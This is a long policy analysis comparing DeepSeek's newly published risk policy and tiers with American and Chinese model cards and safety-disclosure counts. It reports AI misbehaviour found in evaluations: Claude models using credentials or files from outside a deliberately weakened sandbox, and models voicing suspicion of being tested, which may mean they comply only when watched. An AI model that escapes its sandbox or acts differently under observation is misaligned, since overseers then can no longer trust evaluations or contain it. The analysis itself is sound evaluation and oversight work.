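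The tests are more convincing than the vocabulary, because anyone can borrow a phrase like "red line". The laboratory's collection of simulated cyber targets had grown to 32 by February 2026, and building and running such tests takes skilled people and computing power. An institution that only wanted to look responsible could have stopped after publishing the framework. The tests are therefore fairly strong evidence that the laboratory takes safety seriously, but they don't show whether the companies whose models it tested do.

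Neither report shows what those companies do before a release. The laboratory tested R1 after DeepSeek had published the weights, so the results could not have affected the decision to release it. They also don't show whether DeepSeek had run similar tests, what it found, or who approved the release. Evidence about a company has to come from its own documents and conduct, such as DeepSeek's decision to commission a test of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes that test, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings.

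The framework makes it harder for Chinese companies to excuse their silence, because they can't reasonably claim that tests for severe risks are a foreign idea or that nobody in China knows how to run them. An American official who meets Alibaba could ask which zone its latest Qwen model is in, who decided that, and whether they decided it before the release. Alibaba would find it difficult to dismiss these questions as American demands, because their terms come from a state-backed Chinese institution.

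## Reading DeepSeek's risk management policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks in the transparency section of its website on the evening of 3 December 2026. It appears to be the first safety framework from a leading Chinese company. The summary was gone by the next day. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reported, without giving a reason, that DeepSeek had taken the file down.

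DeepSeek may have removed the file to correct the text. It may also have disliked the reaction, since many developers worried that it was about to stop releasing open models, or had second thoughts about the rules. Until DeepSeek explains the removal or restores the file, a foreign government can't be sure that the policy is in force. The government should cite the document by date and keep its own copy, as some social media users did.

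The most detailed public account of DeepSeek's risk management policy is Cheng Qian's article for the technology site Zhidx, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). The published policy summarizes an internal framework, so DeepSeek's staff may be working from a longer text with more exact rules.

### What DeepSeek tests for

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to influence large numbers of people or powerful decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. In the Beijing News report *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, 赵 (2026) notes that this definition includes models that copy themselves, seek power, or create and improve other AI systems. DeepSeek therefore treats automated AI research as part of loss of control, while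 Anthropic gives it a separate threshold.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators have to establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. To explain why the policy separates ability from tendency, 刘 contrasts a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so with one that does. The distinction is sensible for a hosted model but less reassuring for open weights, because users can retrain them.

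The evaluators then estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. According to 程, they must record these estimates, the uncertainty and its sources, how much the model adds to existing risk, and how much it contributes to risk that builds up over time. DeepSeek also plans assessments during training, at deployment and at major updates.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the world's leading closed ones.

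| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the model against the red lines; apply safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release; complete tests without guardrails and consider a staged release; obtain the ethics committee's approval |
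| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show through the red-line analysis that a sufficient safety margin remains, and record it internally; obtain the ethics committee's approval |

DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier in each risk area, regardless of the model's overall ranking. A model could be mediocre at most things and still be L3 for cyberattacks. This is a good rule, because a model that can help a criminal break into a bank is dangerous even if it is weak at other tasks.

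Guancha (观察者网) reports that DeepSeek uses five red lines across the four risk areas. The red lines come from version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which must be recent because the laboratory still listed version 1.5 as current in April.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists some of the alternatives, including pausing the release, substituting another version of the model and removing its dangerous abilities. None of these involves halting training. The Shanghai framework can require a developer to suspend development, and OpenAI's requires a halt for a Critical model, so DeepSeek's policy is weaker on dangers that arise before a model is released.

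### Hosted models and open weights

DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. It assesses these two channels separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that each channel needs its own approval. A model approved for the website would therefore not automatically qualify for open release.

News reports seem to differ on which models DeepSeek must test without guardrails. 程 lists this test among the conditions for L2, which could mean that an L1 model is exempt. But 赵 describes it as a second round of testing for any model whose weights DeepSeek plans to release, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also applies it to open-weight candidates in general. 观察者网 and 刘 say the test applies to "all" such models.

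The requirement almost certainly covers every model meant for open release, whatever its tier. This is compatible with the L2 condition, which requires tests to be finished before the riskier models are approved. It also fits DeepSeek's reasoning, because an L1 model loses its guardrails when downloaded, just as an L3 model does.

Other safeguards remain at least partly in place when someone downloads the weights. DeepSeek says it filters training data and trains its models to behave safely. Filtering is probably harder to undo, because a user would have to supply the missing knowledge. DeepSeek also relies on licence terms that cover the four kinds of harm. That is hard to reconcile with the MIT licence it has mostly used, which lets people use a model for any purpose. To restrict harmful uses, DeepSeek would need a different licence or additional terms, which criminals would ignore.

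The strict L3 rule applies only to releasing weights, so DeepSeek could keep the weights of its strongest model private and still sell access to it. This makes a future refusal to publish weights hard to interpret. Because DeepSeek built its reputation on open models, the refusal would look like a sacrifice made for safety, but it might also be good for business. Delaying the hosted version as well would be much better evidence of caution.

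### A worked example

Suppose a single score measured how well a model could carry out cyberattacks. The table below uses invented numbers and adds a fixed threshold of 65 for comparison.

| Situation | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's model | DeepSeek's tier | Above a fixed threshold of 65? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes a model | 60 | 85 | 70 | L2 | Yes |
| A competitor releases a better open model | 75 | 85 | 70 | L1 | Yes |
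| DeepSeek finishes a stronger model | 75 | 85 | 88 | L3 | Yes |
| American closed models improve | 75 | 95 | 88 | L2 | Yes |

In the first row, DeepSeek's model scores 70, above the best open model and below the best closed one. It is L2, so DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval before it releases the weights. In the second row, the model's hacking ability is unchanged, but a competitor has released an open model that scores 75, so DeepSeek's model is now L1 and neither requirement applies. With a fixed threshold of 65, both requirements would apply in both rows.

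The last two rows show the same effect at the top of the scale, where an American release can unintentionally loosen DeepSeek's safety requirements. A DeepSeek model that scores 88 is L3 when the best closed model scores 85. If an American company then releases a closed model that scores 95, DeepSeek's model drops to L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to demonstrate the safety margin that L3 requires.

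DeepSeek can also loosen them itself. If it releases the model that scores 70 when the best open model scores 60, the comparison score for its next model rises to 70. A later model that scores 69 would be L1. This assumes that DeepSeek's own models count in the comparison, and there is no reported exception for them. DeepSeek could then release models that score 74, 78 and 82, each only slightly ahead of what people could already download. The best open score would have risen from 60 to 82 without any DeepSeek model reaching L3.

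The red-line analysis is supposed to prevent this. Red lines describe outcomes that are unacceptable no matter how many other models could cause them, so an L2 model could fail the analysis even if it were barely better than its competitors. The policy therefore compares a model with others to decide whether it needs close attention, but then judges it at least partly by an absolute standard. The weak point is L1, where DeepSeek can skip the red-line analysis. If a careless competitor released an open model that scored 84, a DeepSeek model that scored 83 would get only the ordinary assessments. DeepSeek's general promise not to go ahead with an unacceptable risk would still apply, but its staff would have less reason to look for such a risk.

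### The case for a relative rule

A relative rule makes sense if withholding a model prevents little harm when the model adds little to what people already have. In the second row of the table, a criminal who couldn't get DeepSeek's model would download the competitor's better one. Researchers, businesses and people who defend computer networks would also lose a useful tool if DeepSeek withheld the model. DeepSeek stresses these benefits, and Yicai Global reports that the company wants to manage the risks while preserving the value of open models.

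Google's framework allows the company to consider what other public models can do, based on a similar argument. A relative rule is also easier to keep up to date than a fixed threshold, because developers can nearly always compare a new model with the best existing ones on current tests.

The argument is stronger for a single release than for a long series of them, because each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little while the abilities available to criminals keep growing. DeepSeek seems to recognize this, since its policy requires evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. Nothing reported so far explains how a large cumulative contribution would change the model's tier.

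A score also doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful to a criminal. A model that scores slightly below the leader but runs on a laptop may be more dangerous, and it would be L1 under DeepSeek's rule.

OpenAI starts from fixed thresholds and would have to announce any adjustment it made because of a competitor. DeepSeek's tiers change automatically when other models improve, and no account of its policy mentions a duty to tell anyone. Disclosure probably matters more in practice than whether thresholds are fixed or relative, because a foreign government can respond to a change it knows about.

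### The ethics committee

DeepSeek has set up an AI ethics committee to oversee the policy. The committee must approve any L2 or L3 model before DeepSeek can release the weights. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee also reviews major changes to the policy and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. It can invite outside experts when necessary.

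China's ethics-review rules require many AI companies to have a committee of this kind, and seven members is the legal minimum, so the committee's existence and size are weak evidence of DeepSeek's intentions. The veto over open weights is more significant because the law doesn't require one.

It is uncertain how independent the veto would be. Some members work on products and operations, and may be under pressure to launch on time. DeepSeek hasn't named the members or explained how they vote, and it is unclear whether its chief executive could overrule them. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from the teams that manage releases. That would be a valuable protection, but the Chinese accounts don't mention it, and ChinaTechNews also wrongly places DeepSeek in Beijing instead of Hangzhou.

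刘 and 观察者网 both ask what DeepSeek will do when safety conflicts with its commercial interests. The committee's first refusal would help answer that question, but outsiders might never hear about it.

### The promised statement in model cards

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. For open models, the card is due at the same time as the weights. Much of the card will cover routine details, such as the model's size, licence, intended uses, known limits and training data.

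The useful part is a new confirmation statement. According to 程, it must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, and summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators. It must also give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release.

This is the easiest promise in the policy for a foreign government to check. When DeepSeek next releases a model, an official can see whether the card includes the statement, whether it covers all four risk areas, and whether its reasons are specific to that model. The reported requirements don't include the model's tier or the models that DeepSeek compared it with. If the card gave both, outsiders could judge whether DeepSeek had applied its own rule correctly.

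### How closely the policy follows the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice has almost the same list of risks as DeepSeek's policy, except that it also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The definitions are even more alike. On chemical and biological weapons, both documents list design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use, in the same order. On loss of control, both refer to people's ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mention many of the same behaviours. IT Home's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) quotes the policy as focusing on systemic risks from "high-impact" dual-use capabilities, and the EU's AI Act also connects systemic risk with high-impact capabilities.

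Shared research could explain why the two lists are similar, but it is unlikely to explain such similar wording. DeepSeek probably worked from the Code or from another text that borrowed from it.

We can only infer why DeepSeek used wording so similar to the Code's. It may be preparing for European regulators, or it may have wanted a respectable template for its first framework and found the Code convenient. The similar wording is good evidence of how DeepSeek wrote the policy, but much weaker evidence of its plans for Europe.

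### What DeepSeek has not disclosed

No account of the policy gives numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead. Outsiders don't know which tests decide a model's tier, or how DeepSeek would rate a model that beats the best open model on one cyber test but loses to it on another. They also don't know how DeepSeek would compare its model with a closed one it can't test, such as Anthropic's restricted Mythos.

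The size of a "sufficient" safety margin is also unknown. DeepSeek must record the margin for an L3 model internally but hasn't promised to publish the full analysis. Although some details could help an attacker, DeepSeek could safely publish the conclusion and the general method. Without them, an American official has to trust that DeepSeek made the most important decision in the policy correctly.

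DeepSeek has not published the results of its past risk evaluations either. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relayed a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the scope and timing of the evaluations are unknown. If the report is right, DeepSeek was testing for severe risks before it had a public policy. The test it commissioned from Concordia AI provides some of the missing information, but only for one model.

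### Which Chinese companies have a framework

DeepSeek is the only major Chinese developer known to have published a framework. The evidence about the others varies in age and quality.

| Company | Published framework | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Published on 3 December 2026; offline the next day, according to 观察者网 |
| Alibaba | No | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| Z.ai | No | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
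| MiniMax | No | METR, December 2025 |
| 01.AI | No | METR, December 2025 |
| Tencent, Moonshot, ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun | None known | No systematic check; none of the five signed the Seoul commitments |

Readers should check the companies' own websites before using this list, since DeepSeek's entry changed overnight. Tencent's long report on Hy4 doesn't count as a framework, because it covers one model and doesn't set rules for later ones.

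Some of these companies are taking precautions anyway. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These measures may do more good than a vague framework would, but a foreign government can't learn from them what the companies would do with a model that remained dangerous. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published its policy, TechNode reported that Alibaba had opened a new Qwen4 model and that MiniMax had launched its flagship M4. Neither company had a known public rule that could have stopped its release.

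## Comparing what is published when a model is released

DeepSeek has promised to put a safety statement in the card for each new model. That promise is only days old, so a comparison of what American and Chinese developers publish about particular models has to use earlier documents.

The American examples are Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, and OpenAI's card for gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. The OpenAI card is old, but it compares fairly with Chinese reports because OpenAI released that model's weights too. The Chinese examples are Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3, Moonshot's account of how it reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the safety material in a journal paper on DeepSeek's R1. Tencent's report on Hy4 is probably closer to an American card than these three, but the three are more typical of what Chinese developers publish when they publish anything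 about severe risks.

| Model | Risks tested | Main numbers | Outside testers | Safeguards | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, influence campaigns, misbehaviour by the model | Used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of sandbox scenarios; rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws | METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Filters on the public version; vetted access to the other | With the release, 9 November 2026 |
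| gpt-oss-120b | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Scores for the ordinary model and for versions retrained to be dangerous | Outside experts reviewed the method | Filtered training data; training to refuse | With the weights, 5 August 2025 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 84.5% on one test of finding flaws; 130 of 869 tasks on a test of exploiting them | Security partners, but the card has no results from them | Two-week delay before releasing the weights | Launched 14 August 2026; card accompanies the weights |
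| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyberattacks | 81% on a hacking test, down from 90.5% | None known | Removed cyberattack material from the training data | 23 October 2026, 12 days before the weights |
| DeepSeek R1 | Harmful answers and attempts to get around refusals | Scores on public and in-house safety tests | None, though the journal's referees reviewed the paper | Filters on the hosted version | 17 September 2025, almost eight months after the weights |

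### What Anthropic reported about Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same model with different guardrails. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an older, less capable Claude model answers when Fable's filters block a request.

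Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low. The model's card only updates an argument that Anthropic made in full three months earlier in its *Risk Report* (2026), so an analyst needs both documents to understand the rating. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misbehaviour it had missed was very unlikely to extend across all situations. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims were wrong. The rating is therefore a judgement based on many claims, and no single test score could confirm or refute it.

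Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5 and about the same as Opus 5.5 at 3.3%.

That may be a huge improvement in a few months, but Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and warned that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. A model that recognises a test might respect the sandbox only during the test. Models can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so the number of times they voice suspicion is probably an underestimate. Anthropic had already listed this limitation in its August report, acknowledging that awareness of evaluations might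 be more common than it believed.

A foreign official should therefore quote the 3.1% together with the warning, and shouldn't treat the figure as the rate at which Mythos 5.2 breaks rules in ordinary use. That reading would also be wrong because the sandbox was weakened, and a customer's system might be much better or worse protected.

The card also covers biological weapons in detail. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks. One task involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and so are presumably a safer stand-in for human pathogens. Of the 16 participants in that task, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

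Although these numbers suggest that the model helps a great deal, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for helping people create new biological or chemical weapons. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

The exercise comes closer than the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests to measuring how much a model helps people, because people used the model in it. But the participants and graders only estimated what would have happened without the model.

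Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but complains that nobody outside the company knows how high the number would have had to be to change it. The framework has the same weakness, because its thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. He also disputes the card's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. An outsider could hardly have made this objection to a report that gave only an overall safety rating.

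Anthropic publishes some unflattering results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without the usual production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company evaluated. A company that only wanted a good reputation would have preferred to leave that out. Such admissions are better evidence of honesty than the card's length, though Anthropic still chooses most of the tests.

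The number of blocked requests doesn't measure safety by itself. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, the filters have become better at recognising harmless requests. But the number would also fall if the filters let more dangerous requests through.

### An American card for an open model

For an open-weight model, a reader needs to know what a capable attacker could turn it into after downloading it without the safeguards. OpenAI tried to answer this question in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

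OpenAI tested the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and found that it didn't reach the company's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. It then retrained the model, as an attacker would, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained versions fell short of High. Outside experts commented on the method.

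OpenAI also asked whether the release would give people biological capabilities that they couldn't get from existing open models, including Chinese ones. It found that on most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching the retrained gpt-oss-120b without being retrained itself. OpenAI used this kind of reasoning 16 months before DeepSeek did in its three tiers. A Chinese official could reasonably point this out to an American who called DeepSeek's relative rule reckless. But OpenAI had also checked the model against a fixed threshold, and it published the comparison.

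The findings are weak evidence about open models in December 2026, which are much more capable. But the method is still a good standard for any developer that releases weights, and it would suit Chinese developers particularly well.

### What Z.ai reported about GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's own services, so the delay applied only to the weights, which Z.ai could not take back once released.

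Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed results on hacking. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. It improved more at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the 869 tasks with six hours for each, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. The best American model in Z.ai's table solved 293.

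The card describes Z.ai's test setup better than many safety reports describe theirs. The model worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at maximum reasoning effort. Z.ai gave it unlimited time on CyberGym, ran each task once, and blocked most websites so that it couldn't look up the answers. Another laboratory could repeat the tests from this description, which also shows that Z.ai made a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities.

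In the card, GLM-5.3 narrowly beats Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, by 84.5% to 83.8%. But Z.ai labels the Fable result "w/ fallback", meaning that Anthropic's guardrails were on and a different Claude model could take over when they blocked a request. The result therefore doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than Fable 5 without its guardrails.

The card reports no results on biological or chemical weapons, on how often the model refuses dangerous requests, or on how easily users can get around those refusals. These omissions matter because CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found that GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

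The card also doesn't describe what happened during the two-week delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that vetted security partners took part in a safety evaluation before Z.ai released the weights. The card doesn't include what the partners found, whether Z.ai changed the model as a result, or what finding would have made it wait longer. The delay is evidence of caution and gave defenders two weeks to prepare, but it didn't make the decision to release the weights any easier to check.

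Z.ai presents the scores partly as an achievement. It calls GLM-5.3 "state of the art" on CyberGym and lists the hacking results alongside those for programming and office work. American developers also advertise their models' cyber skills, since customers use them to find and fix flaws. A hacking score is safety information even when it appears in marketing, because it measures a dangerous capability. A safety assessment also has to explain how much danger the developer was willing to accept, which Z.ai's card does not do.

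### What Moonshot and DeepSeek reported

Moonshot disclosed much less than Z.ai about its tests, but it did publish a figure for how much a safeguard changed its model, which developers rarely do. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

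Removing the material doubled the share of the hacking test that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But its score of 81% was still far above the previous Kimi model's 33%, and the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase from one model to the next.

Moonshot's approach suits an open-weight model because it still has an effect after someone downloads the weights. A useful follow-up would be a test like OpenAI's, in which experts retrain the model on attack material and measure how quickly the lost ability returns. If the ability returned in an afternoon, the approach would offer little protection against a competent criminal, despite the 81% figure.

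Moonshot also publicly acknowledged giving up some performance on a test that customers care about, which makes its disclosure somewhat more credible. Moonshot published it 12 days before the weights, early enough for foreign governments to ask questions, though the company had no duty to answer them.

DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025, but its fullest disclosure about the model did not come until 17 September, when *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's supplement includes a safety report with results from public tests, DeepSeek's own tests, tests in several languages, and attempts to trick the model into answering dangerous questions.

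DeepSeek concluded that R1 by itself was moderately safe, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much safer with DeepSeek's filters. A government worried about downloaded copies should look at the result without filters. The researchers acknowledged that tricks could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability could make such plans more practical, and that users could undo its protections by retraining it.

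Most of these tests measured whether R1 would give a harmful answer, not how much its answers would help someone cause a disaster. A model that could help make nerve agents can still score well if it refuses to, while one that explains how to pick a lock can score badly. The R1 report is therefore a weak substitute for a dangerous-capability evaluation.

Peer review seems to have improved the report. Elizabeth Gibney wrote in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* (Nature, 2025) that DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to the referees' comments. American developers rarely submit their system cards to similar review. But the review came far too late to affect the release, and anyone who wanted R1 already had it by September.

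### What Chinese developers disclose more fully

Chinese developers often disclose much more than American developers about how they built a model. Anthropic published a lengthy card for Mythos 5, but *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section of the 5.2 card.

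Z.ai, by contrast, describes the methods behind its GLM models in a technical report and on its website. SemiAnalysis could list the technique that reduces the computation needed for long inputs, the method for training the model on long tasks, and the training software, which Z.ai has released for anyone to use. DeepSeek explains R1's training method step by step in its Nature paper, and reports in the supplement that training R1 cost about $294,000, on top of the much larger cost of the base model.

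Open weights also let readers check some facts for themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, while the Hugging Face page for the released files shows 753 billion. An analyst can determine the model's size by inspecting the files, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for Mythos.

Some of this information is directly relevant to safety. Z.ai discloses that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, that all the improvement came from later training, and that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during that training. This should worry foreign governments because it shows that a model's ability to exploit flaws can more than double without repeating the most expensive stage of training. Others who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 might have been able to do something similar.

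Technical openness can also increase the danger, since detailed instructions help careless developers as well as careful ones. It doesn't replace a safety assessment either, because even complete knowledge of a model's architecture doesn't show whether the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Chinese developers are open about most of what they publish on, but an American analyst could fairly call them secretive about their decisions on severe risks.

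### Where the 3.6% figure comes from

The best-known attempt to count how often Chinese developers report on safety is by SemiAnalysis, which reviewed releases by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The count covered models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's summary of a Reuters report. A release passed if the company had published a safety result that readers could match to that specific model.

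Of 857 releases, 31 (3.6%) passed. Only nine of those had the result available at or before launch, and the results for the other 22 came later, as R1's did. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety information but no result that readers could match to the model.

The count measures only what companies published. They may have tested many of the 813 models privately, so it would be wrong to conclude that only 3.6% of Chinese models are tested for safety.

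The 3.6% also depends heavily on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis counted every size and every dated snapshot of a model separately. Alibaba's Qwen3 launch in April 2025, for example, included eight main models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. If a company published a thorough safety report on the largest model in such a family and nothing on the others, it would score one in eight, or 12.5%. If it then released an updated snapshot of each model without a new report, its score would fall to 6.25%, even though it had not withdrawn anything.

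Many of those failures would hardly matter. A model with 0.6 billion parameters can run on a phone and is far too weak to plan a major cyberattack, so few people would want its developer to spend months testing it for that. Snapshots are more complicated because some contain only small corrections, but GLM-5.3 shows that an update can be much more dangerous than the version before it.

The same problem affects the comparison between start-ups and large companies. SemiAnalysis found results for 20 of 317 releases by start-ups and 11 of 540 by large companies. The last two columns of the table divide the totals by the number of companies in each group.

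| Group | Releases | Releases with a result | Share | Releases per company | Results per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% | 63 | 4.0 |
| Four large companies | 540 | 11 | 2.0% | 135 | 2.8 |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% | 95 | 3.4 |

The start-ups look three times as open as the large companies by share of releases, but less than one and a half times as open by results per company. Much of the difference between the two measures arises because the average large company released more than twice as many models.

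The start date also lowers the figure. Hardly any developer in any country published safety results for its models in 2021, so the early releases are weak evidence of how Chinese companies behave now. A table by year would be more useful, especially if it showed whether the share rose after 17 companies signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024.

### What a count of flagships might show

A foreign government cares most about each company's strongest models, so a count of flagships would be more informative. SemiAnalysis doesn't seem to have published one, and the share of flagships with results can't be worked out from the totals. Suppose the nine companies had each released eight flagships since 2021, or 72 in all. The share would be 43% if all 31 results were for flagships, and 14% if only ten were. Both figures are much higher than 3.6%, though neither would be good.

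The analyst would also have to decide what counts as a safety result. SemiAnalysis refers to an "evaluation note" for GLM-5.3, which may be the model card or a separate document. Z.ai meets the standard if hacking scores are enough, but the card falls short if the result has to cover refusals or biological weapons. R1 meets the standard if any safety result counts, but probably not if the result has to cover severe risks.

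The most damaging figure in the count is the nine releases with results at or before launch, because it doesn't depend on the denominator. Nine large or well-known developers averaged one such release each in more than five and a half years. Even if all nine releases were flagships, most of these companies' important models must have come out without a published safety result. The record has improved a little since the count ended, with Tencent's report on Hy4 and Moonshot's disclosure.

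No matching count of American releases appears to exist. The Future of Life Institute grades the practices of both American and Chinese developers, but it doesn't count their releases. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how a Norwegian research centre compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and how easily outsiders could verify them. That comparison helps in judging the quality of the cards, but it can't show how many models were released without one.

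Nobody can say how unusual 3.6% is without an American figure. The American share would certainly be well below 100% under the same rules, because Google, Meta and Microsoft have all released families of small open models in many sizes, and OpenAI releases dated snapshots.

American developers would very likely still be far ahead on flagship models. Anthropic published three full cards in ten weeks: the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September; the Opus 5.5 card three weeks later; and the Mythos 5.2 card on 9 November. That is a third of the number of Chinese releases that had a timely result in the whole period SemiAnalysis studied.

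### American releases with a late card or none

Anthropic is not typical of every American developer, and some important American models have come out without a system card. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told TechCrunch that it wouldn't publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). GPT-4.1 came in three sizes, so under SemiAnalysis's rules it would have counted as three releases with no result at launch.

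Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). People could already use the model, so the label did nothing to reduce the risk. xAI took six weeks, launching Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and publishing its card on 20 August.

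A late model card does less harm when the model is closed. If Google had found a serious danger while writing its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could have added filters or withdrawn the model. DeepSeek could not have done either for the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded when the Nature paper came out. An analyst comparing delays should therefore count an open model's delay from the day its weights became public, and treat a three-week delay as worse for an open model than for a hosted one.

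All three American cases came before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. When a large American developer publishes a model card on time now, that is partly a sign of compliance with the law. Moonshot has no such duty in China, so the timing of its disclosure is better evidence of the company's own intentions than the same timing would be from OpenAI or Google.

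## Checking the documents against outside tests, ratings and witnesses

American developers publish more about safety, but outsiders can test the Chinese models much more freely. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4 Pro and experiment on it. The leading American models are mostly closed, and their developers restrict access for users in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested some American models anyway, but a Chinese tester can normally reach only the public version with its guardrails on. The developer can also change that version or close the tester's account. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an exception because its weights are public.

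A Chinese analyst has other ways to check American documents. People who have worked for American developers sometimes criticise them in public, and courts and investigators can obtain internal records.

### What a tester can learn from the weights

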